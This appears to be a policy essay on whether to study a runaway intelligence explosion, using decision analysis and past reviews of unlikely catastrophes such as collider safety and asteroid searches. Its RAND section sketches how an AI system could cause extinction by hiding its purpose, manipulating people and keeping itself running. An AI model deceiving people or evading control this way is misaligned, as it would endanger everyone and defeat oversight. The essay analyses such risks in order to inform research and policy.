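The imperfect study has some value at any probability between about 0.25 and 8.4 per cent. Below that range, the danger would be too unlikely to justify preparation even if the study raised an alarm. Above it, the government should prepare even if the study finds nothing. Two officials who put the probability at 0.5 and 5 per cent would disagree about whether to prepare, but both should want the study if it costs less than about 0.1. In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk recommended starting from the decision for the same reason. The probability of doom matters to people because it affects particular choices, so an analyst should first find the threshold at which each choice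 would change.

A study has no value if it cannot change the decision. In this example, that happens if the false alarm rate reaches about 40 per cent, because an alarm then no longer raises the probability above 2 per cent. It also happens if officials would ignore an alarm, or if they have no preparation that works.

A late result also lowers the study's value. If preparation takes a year and the result arrives six months before the danger, the study is worthless. If half of the dangerous explosions would happen before the result arrived, the study's value would drop from 0.29 to about 0.10, and if three-quarters would, the value would be roughly zero. A rough answer this year may therefore be worth more than a careful one in three years.

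The saving is the most doubtful number in the example, because nobody has shown that any available measure would halve the harm from a runaway. If preparation prevented only 1 per cent of the loss, it would at best break even, and a perfect forecast would be useless. But research can improve the preparation as well as the forecast. If researchers found a way to halve the loss for 0.25 instead of 1, preparing at once would leave an expected loss of 0.75. The government would gain 0.25 without learning anything about the probability.

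### When the probabilities are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has figures fit for this kind of calculation. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents among similar drivers, but no set of past events resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Astronomers can use physics and thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones should happen, but no comparable theory covers technical progress and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" because they rest on personal judgment.

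These judgments vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2022 forecasting tournament whose participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Among the AI experts, a quarter said 12 per cent or more and another quarter 0.25 per cent or less.

We cannot tell from track records which forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who knows just as much but never gives a figure below 1 per cent, and so wildly exaggerates rare dangers. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 per cent confident that the first forecaster would score better.

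The lack of data and theory behind these probability estimates is a strong argument against using them to justify restrictions, which is how Narayanan and Kapoor mainly use it. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The argument is much weaker against research, because a research grant restricts nobody and gaps in data and theory are a reason to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible, and they want governments to respond faster to new evidence. They also consider forecasts of milestones such as AI's effects on jobs useful, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

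One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk is high. Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends stating probabilities because they make forecasters accountable and complement scenario planning. Accountability works for questions that will be answered within a few years, such as when AI systems will complete month-long projects, but it is of little use for a catastrophe that would happen at most once.

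The objection still somewhat weakens the case for study. If the true probability were 0.01 per cent, the imperfect study in the example would be worth nothing, and opinion surveys cannot rule out that figure. The claim that the probability is not negligible therefore has to rest on evidence about how a runaway would happen. There is more of this evidence than in 2024, though much less about loss of control than about the speed of progress.

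### Tiny probabilities and vast harms

Philosophers have a different worry about arguments from catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described it in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless his victim gives him money. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the mugger can raise the number of deaths until the expected harm outweighs the loss of any sum he demands. Someone who always minimises expected loss would have to pay, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no satisfactory answer to this problem. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold it as a dialogue in which the mugger instead offers the mathematician Blaise Pascal an enormous reward.

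Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) brings the problem closer to real research on catastrophes. The mugger, now in a pub, tries to persuade Pascal to buy him a pint by citing plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it. Supporters of research on runaway AI invite the same suspicion if they justify it by multiplying a tiny probability by trillions of future lives.

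Philosophers have proposed several solutions. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) considers how far it helps if Pascal allows for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. Others point out that for every baseless promise one can imagine an opposite one, such as a second stranger who will reward Pascal for keeping his money, so the two cancel out. None of these proposals is generally accepted, but the case for studying a runaway doesn't depend on them, because the worked example didn't use a tiny probability or an enormous loss. It used a probability of 1 per cent, when people buy fire insurance against much less likely events, and a loss only 100 times the cost of preparation, without counting future generations.

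A runaway is far more likely to occur than to be prevented by any single project. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares work on causes of this kind to voting, which people consider reasonable even though one ballot rarely decides an election. The comparison is fair if many small contributions add up to a real effect, but it doesn't justify a project with no plausible way to help.

Economists have debated a problem mathematically related to the mugging. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. He assumed that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as people approach having nothing, and that people have only a limited number of observations from which to learn how widely outcomes can vary. Because extreme events are rare, the data never fully exclude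 a very wide spread. This produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of disasters falls more slowly than their harm to welfare grows as they get bigger. People should then be willing to give up an unlimited amount today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. An analyst can remove the infinity by capping the worst possible loss, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap.

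Weitzman wanted governments to judge each danger case by case rather than spend without limit, and he objected to treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero. He listed "runaway computer systems" among the handful of disasters that might compare with the worst climate change, though he felt none of them was nearly as critical.

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) showed how much the theorem depends on its assumptions, since a fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. In the paper's simplified version, α measures how steeply welfare falls as consumption approaches zero, and k measures how quickly the probability of such low consumption shrinks. Expected welfare is finite only if 2 + k − α is greater than zero. For example, it is finite when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but the expected loss is infinite when α = 3.5 and k = 1.

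Nordhaus also thought the infinite case unrealistic. A society that reasoned this way would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. He added that the theorem contains no policies. If nobody can prevent the very worst outcomes, they have no bearing on which policy to choose. He still agreed that improbable disasters sometimes matter a great deal and deserve careful attention. The theorem gives a good reason not to dismiss a runaway as too unlikely to consider, but it doesn't help anyone choose among the many imaginable disasters.

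### Which scenarios merit study

Narayanan and Kapoor observe that governments do not worry much about alien invasion. If a large harm and an unknown probability were enough to justify research, aliens would qualify, and so would anything in a science-fiction film. A scenario deserves serious study if it meets further conditions:

- Researchers can divide the path to disaster into steps and examine them separately.
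- Observations support at least some of those steps.
- No well-understood limit already keeps the harm small.
- Research could change the estimate or improve the response in the time available.
- Somebody has the power to act on the results.

An alien invasion fails most of these tests. Nobody has observed any of the steps that would lead to one, and it is unclear what a government would do with the findings of a study. Genetically modified crops fail the test about limits, if Weitzman is right. He reasoned that natural selection has already tried countless genetic combinations, so a plant bred for human purposes is unlikely to overwhelm wild ones.

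Researchers can study the runaway scenario without knowing its probability. They can examine automation, the acceleration of progress and loss of control separately, and they already have data on the first two. Experiments could help show whether a shortage of compute would limit an intelligence explosion. Only a few companies train the leading models, so governments know whom to approach. The case for studying the scenario is weakest on loss of control, because there is little evidence and nobody knows which responses would work.

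A scenario that no longer meets these conditions can be dropped. If experiments showed that software progress must stall without new chips, there would be little reason to study a sudden software runaway, though slower routes would remain.

### Precaution and robust decisions

RAND, an American policy research institute, uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people do not know or agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities relate. There are several proposed rules for making decisions in such situations.

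The best-known approach is the precautionary principle. In its strong form, it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) rejected this version because "it leads in no directions at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so the principle forbids them all. Applied to AI, it would forbid building more capable systems because people might lose control of them, and forbid stopping because that could delay medical cures.

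Sunstein later defended a narrower rule, the *Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), under which governments take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. He argued that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians also put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. These are good reasons to correct for neglect. But almost anything is possible, so governments need something like the conditions above to decide which catastrophes count.

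Robust decision-making is a way to choose actions without searching for a single probability. Lempert and Popper developed it at RAND from the early 1990s, while working on climate change and eastern Europe's transition to market economies. They look for actions that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives in whatever future arrives. Lempert (2019) writes in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the computing is meant to improve decisions rather than predictions. Analysts propose a policy, run a model thousands or even millions of times under different assumptions, and find the conditions in which the policy fails. Lempert describes such a test of a regional transport plan for Sacramento, California, which had to improve mobility and equity while meeting strict limits on greenhouse gases.

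A miniature version is possible with the numbers used earlier. Suppose the study costs 0.05. The table gives the average loss in three futures and needs no probability of danger:

| Policy | No danger | Danger, with time to use the study | Danger before the study ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Study, then prepare after an alarm | 0.15 | 60.85 | 100.05 |
| Prepare now | 1 | 51 | 51 |

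Studying first looks attractive in the first two futures. If there is no danger, it costs about a seventh as much as immediate preparation, and if there is danger, it delivers about four-fifths of the benefit. In the third future it fails completely. A planner would therefore add to the study any preparation cheap enough to start at once, then test the combination.

The method has limits. Researchers have no trusted model of runaway intelligence to run a million times, and a policy that works in every future on their list may fail in one they left out. Someone also has to choose the list, and including an alien invasion would make alien defences look prudent. Planners therefore still have to judge which futures are plausible, though those judgments can be less precise than a probability estimate. The method's main advantage for AI may be political, because sceptics and worriers can test the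 same plan without first agreeing on a probability. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that such methods can repair "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public.

### Waiting for better knowledge

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but don't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

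Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. In 2009 nobody could have written a useful emergency plan for AI agents built on large language models, because no such agents existed. By 2026 there was much more to study, but companies had come to rely on AI systems for their own research. An intelligence explosion would also shorten the period when people know enough to act and still can. In the faster of the two calculations in the previous section, a year of progress at today's pace eventually takes about five weeks, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

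Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct later. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) similarly recommends that regulators facing irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood buy an "option" to prevent them later. For AI, such an option might be a legal power that officials hold in reserve or an emergency plan that they keep up to date. In the worked example, if a study's result would otherwise arrive too late to use, an option that lets officials prepare in time restores the study's value and is worth up to 0.29.

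The hope that future AI will do most of the work gives no reason to postpone studying the runaway scenario itself, because a trustworthy superintelligence cannot help people who lose control before they have one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a common version of this hope, in which the only problem that matters now is ensuring that superintelligent systems pursue the aims people intend. Supporters argue that nothing else will matter if this fails, and that the systems can solve the other problems if it succeeds.

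It may still be a reason to postpone some of the related work. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that if AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching harder for drugs by hand today has limited value, because the later effort will far exceed the earlier one. They also see little value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect late in the process, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

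They argue against waiting for AI to solve problems that arrive before it is able to. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and then control the superintelligence that could otherwise have restored the balance of power. Some opportunities to act also close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms may persist, as the last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

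Another opportunity, an agreement to share power, exists only while nobody knows who will lead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. The agreement would work only if the winner kept its promise, which MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge would require making it binding.

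AI may also be unable to speed up human institutions. Treaties can take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn a subject, and leaders serve terms of several years. Early work can also make AI useful sooner. Procurement rules that prevent ministers from using advanced AI could leave them without its advice during the months when they need it most, and work on changing those rules can start now.

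The same reasoning can help decide which work on a runaway to do first. Detailed models of an economy after an explosion can probably wait, since later AI systems could build better ones quickly. Companies need to start recording how fast AI research is speeding up now, because nobody can take those measurements afterward. Work on laws that give officials access to those records should also start early, because although a future AI system might draft one in seconds, legislators would still need months to debate and pass it.

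## How have other unlikely catastrophes been examined?

Governments and scientists have studied other unlikely disasters. Physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Astronomers search for asteroids that might hit Earth. British officials planned for a pandemic, and a public inquiry later examined why the plan failed. Some of this work settled the question it addressed, but some contained mistakes that nobody noticed for years.

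### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb at Los Alamos, New Mexico, feared that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the burning air could in principle heat the air around it until the reaction spread across the planet. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" (quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

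In a 1991 interview quoted by the user undefined314 on Physics Forums, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that his Los Alamos colleague Edward Teller had put Emil Konopinski on the problem. No outside body ordered a review. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in a secret report in August 1946, a year after the first test.

They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy that its electrons would radiate away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes, and the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they chose the most dangerous assumption. For instance, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three assumed that every collision caused a reaction.

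Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. To heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a fission bomb would have needed to burn more than a thousand tonnes of material with perfect efficiency. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The three concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a spreading fire, but they called their argument complex and poorly supported by experiment, and asked for more work.

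That work took decades. In 1979 two scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. By then the United States had tested hundreds of nuclear weapons. Teller had written to a colleague in October 1945 that the risk was greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. The calculation was sound, but the physicists had judged a risk to everyone on Earth in secret, and the written version came too late for anyone to use it to stop the first test.

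### The collider reviews

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York state, smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999 a magazine reader feared that it might make a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm this fear but mentioned that the machine might instead make "strangelets", specks of a hypothetical form of matter. He considered a strangelet disaster implausible, but newspapers took up the story. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts that Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, then appointed a committee to investigate. Wilczek was one of its four members.

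In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three ways a particle collision might cause a disaster. It might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might shift empty space into a lower-energy state, a change that would spread through the universe at the speed of light. It might also produce a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, that converted ordinary nuclei into more strange matter until nothing else remained. They dismissed the black hole quickly, because gravity in a RHIC collision would be at least 10²² times too weak to form one.

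The risk estimate for the change in empty space relied on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide with one another and with stars and planets. About 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and none has set off the change. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's collisions by the natural ones gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability of disaster.

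Strangelets were harder to exclude. Four things would all have to be true:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Very small pieces of it last long enough to matter.
- A collision of heavy nuclei can produce such a piece.
- The piece has a negative charge, so that it attracts nuclei instead of repelling them.

Jaffe and colleagues gave reasons to doubt each condition. They also pointed out that iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times without destroying it. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it could do harm, while one made in a collider could be almost at rest. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz avoided this problem in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by using collisions in open space. Strangelets made there would eventually fall into new stars and blow them up, so the observed rate of exploding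 stars limits how often strangelets can form. From this they calculated that the risk from RHIC was at most 2 in a billion a year. That limit doesn't hold if strangelets decay before they reach a star, so the committee relied mainly on theory.

An upper limit of 2 in a billion a year on the risk of disaster allows an expected loss of about 130 lives over ten years (2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6.5 billion people). The true risk could be far lower, or zero. Still, few safety regulators would approve an experiment on the assurance that it should kill no more than 130 people on average. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent quotes a claim that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". The same annual limit allows a 63 per cent chance of disaster over that time. Jaffe and colleagues said that they did not try to decide what risk was acceptable, but Kent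 (2000) noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that they added this disclaimer only in a revised version.

RHIC began colliding nuclei in 2000. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, went through a similar process for its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Its management asked a panel of independent experts for a safety report, published in 2003, and later commissioned five physicists, four of them from CERN, to update it. In the update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays have already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about 10³¹ across the visible universe.

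Ellis and colleagues also had to account for speed. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while a slower one made by the LHC might stay. So they looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes were dangerous, these stars would have vanished long ago. They concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". The LHC produced its first collisions in 2009 and has done no such harm since.

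### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|not A) · P(not A).

P(X|A) means the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is the only part that a safety report supplies. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, the catastrophe remains unlikely, say one in a thousand. Then

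P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Below about one in a million, a smaller calculated risk makes hardly any difference:

| Risk according to the report | Overall risk, with the same chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
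| 1 in a million | about 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

The last row has a real precedent. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the five LHC reviewers, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at an Oxford conference, though physicists published no such figure.

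One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. The strangelet argument based on exploding stars has about 30 steps. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is about 0.3 per cent.

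Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was an error of theory, because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. Los Alamos predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because the model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

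The collider argument also had a flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out after RHIC had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if planets often exploded. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect by considering when the Earth formed compared with other planets, and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion a year.

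This correction also shows the main difficulty with the formula, which is that the result depends heavily on P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and nobody knows how to estimate it. A flaw need not mean that the danger is real, since the repaired argument gave a lower maximum risk than the strangelet calculation from exploding stars. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues imagined a society willing to accept up to 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They saw no good reason to assume a figure that low and wanted specialists from outside physics to examine it. A physicist could reasonably reply that nobody had found a plausible way for the disaster to happen, so the chance was far below 0.15 per cent even without the report, but under the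 formula that claim needs an argument too.

Independent arguments reduce the problem, because if two unrelated arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only once in a million cases. The LHC case had several such layers. A black hole would be dangerous only if it did not evaporate, lost its electric charge, and could swallow the Earth quickly even though its natural counterparts had not already destroyed dense stars. Ord and colleagues also suggest having a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team assesses it neutrally, with each criticising the other in turn.

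Their method does not forbid every action. Dropping a pencil and keeping hold of it seem equally unlikely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out, like the opposite promises in Pascal's mugging. A collider is different because physicists had described specific ways it might do harm.

### Searching for asteroids

Astronomers can work out decades ahead where each known asteroid will be. In 1998, at the request of Congress, NASA set out to find within ten years 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids at least one kilometre across. An impact by one of these could cause a global disaster. Astronomers reached the target around 2010, and none of the large asteroids they found is on course to hit the Earth in the coming century.

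In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of the estimated 25,000. Congress had not provided the money to meet the target, and the space telescope that NASA designed for the search had not yet launched.

In December 2024 astronomers using a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across and big enough to devastate a city. By late January 2025 the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 had passed 1 per cent, the threshold at which an international network of observatories sends out a warning. The chance peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell to almost nothing within a week.

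The astronomers' estimates rose and then fell because they were narrowing down where the asteroid could pass, not because they had corrected a mistake. If the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line a hundred Earths long that includes the Earth, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations halve the line and the Earth is still on it, the chance doubles to 2 per cent. Once the line is short enough to exclude the Earth, the risk disappears. It is therefore quite common for the estimated risk to rise before it disappears.

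The asteroid search has reduced the estimated danger without anyone moving an asteroid, mostly by showing that the large ones would miss Earth. It also used a threshold agreed in advance, so nobody had to decide during a scare whether a 1 per cent chance of impact was worth announcing.

### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

For years the British government ranked pandemic influenza among the most serious risks facing the country, and it did not consider a pandemic unlikely. Before 2020, many experts thought Britain was among the world's best-prepared countries. After the Covid-19 pandemic, the government set up a public inquiry under Heather Hallett, a former judge, with power to compel witnesses and documents. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, an influenza one.

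Britain's only pandemic strategy before Covid-19 dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. It assumed the virus would inevitably spread widely, so officials planned to cope with illness and death more than to prevent them. They had no system ready for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and had given little thought to lockdowns. In 2016 they had already rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, in an exercise called Alice, but they did not act on all of its lessons. When Covid-19 arrived, the government virtually abandoned the strategy.

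Hallett recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios, holding a national exercise at least every three years, and creating an independent body to advise on preparedness. The government held a large pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025.

The failure happened because officials based their preparations on one version of the danger, not because they ignored it or misjudged its probability. It is tempting to plan for runaway intelligence in the same way, because a sudden explosion in software is the most vivid version. Emergency plans built only around that version might be useless if people lost control during a slower expansion of chips and factories.

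### RAND's study of extinction

RAND applied this kind of examination to AI in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in May 2025, according to the technology news site The Sociable. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed the project and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worried more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI, and he doubted that forecasts of extinction were of much use to policymakers. With an engineer and a mathematician, he tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, and did not estimate a probability or consider whether a system would want to.

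They examined three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Disease.** A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But a combination of germs could probably kill nearly everyone, if the AI system could also reach the communities that isolated themselves.
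- **Heating the planet.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and industry could produce that much.

The researchers found the hypothesis partly wrong, because they judged two of the routes possible, though immensely difficult. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to adopt it as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps unintentionally.

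He opposes halting AI development because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. Instead, he recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and research on AI safety. These measures are the most useful part of the study because they would be worthwhile even if AI never threatened anyone, and the researchers arrived at them without agreeing on a probability.

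*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the campaigning non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI system smarter than its examiners could cause extinction by routes other than the three they considered. This is a fair criticism of any finding that extinction is nearly impossible, but it weakens a finding that extinction is possible much less.

The Observatory's other objection, that those who seize power seldom kill everyone, matters more here. In 1940 the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The comparison is loose, since the German army had already invaded, but people can lose control without dying out. RAND asked only about extinction, so an outcome in which billions lived under AI systems they could not remove would have counted as a failed extinction. The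 study therefore provides little evidence about how likely a runaway is.

### What carries over to runaway AI

The physicists got their strongest results by finding one step in the disaster that seemed physically impossible. A shortage of compute might similarly prevent a sudden software explosion. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could make the most dangerous assumption at every point and still show that the fire would go out, whereas the most dangerous assumptions about AI research lead to an explosion. For now, the method cannot rule out the runaway scenario, but it can identify the assumptions on which an explosion depends.

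Ord's formula also applies differently. It matters for claims that an intelligence explosion is nearly impossible, but changes little when the calculated risk is already several per cent. Suppose an argument about compute would, if sound, leave a 0.1 per cent chance of an explosion by 2030, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case an explosion is 20 per cent likely. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 20, or about 6 per cent. If the argument instead made an explosion 99 per cent certain, the same doubts would lower that figure to about 75 per cent.

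AI has no equivalent of the cosmic rays, a natural process that has been running the experiment for billions of years. As Narayanan and Kapoor objected, it also has no comparable past cases from which to calculate a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this gap is one of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials, and experts' rough judgments are often all that a decision-maker has. That is true, but the engineers had damaged seals from earlier flights to examine. The nearest equivalents for AI are records of systems that misbehaved and measurements of how much AI speeds up research.

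A few AI companies hold most of those records. Kent, Tegmark, Bostrom and Ord could find weaknesses in the collider arguments because the physicists had published them, and anyone can check an asteroid's predicted path against shared observations. Outsiders cannot check AI companies' figures this way. The chance of an undetected flaw in a safety argument is therefore probably higher for AI than for the colliders.

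A runaway also differs from an asteroid strike because it would result from decisions by companies and governments, which a forecast could change. They might slow down because a study alarmed them, or speed up because a rival had ignored it. Brookhaven could have delayed RHIC without losing much, whereas an AI company that waits may fall behind its competitors. The atomic bomb is the closest of the older cases in this respect, since its designers believed they were racing Germany. So researchers would do better to estimate the chance of a runaway under different courses of action than to seek a single probability. These could include full automation without a pause, or automation that stops when people can no longer check the work.

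## Could studying the scenario do harm?

Critics fear that research on runaway AI would draw attention away from present problems, help AI companies, speed up an arms race or lead to bad laws. Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence object that governments will study the danger instead of stopping it.

### Attention to present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". AI systems already repeat social biases, spread misinformation and produce deepfake pornography, and time ministers spend on extinction is time they can't spend on these problems. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee likewise called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers. The same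 article includes the complaint that rich countries worry about future suffering while ignoring what people elsewhere already endure. But the committee did not rule out a catastrophe, and it noted the lack of early-warning indicators, which research could provide.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether such narratives do distract people. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. Two experiments used Americans and the third used both Americans and Britons. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York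 Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

If warnings about extinction distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower. The headlines about existential risk changed the ratings of immediate harms by these amounts:

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second | Third |
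|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The only sign of distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the third. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

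These results make it hard to argue that a report on runaway AI would stop voters caring about deepfakes, but they are much weaker evidence about governments. The participants, who came from a paid online panel, read five headlines and could rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas a finance ministry has to divide a limited budget between programmes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms. Testing that would require tracking budgets, staff and parliamentary time before and after a government takes up the scenario.

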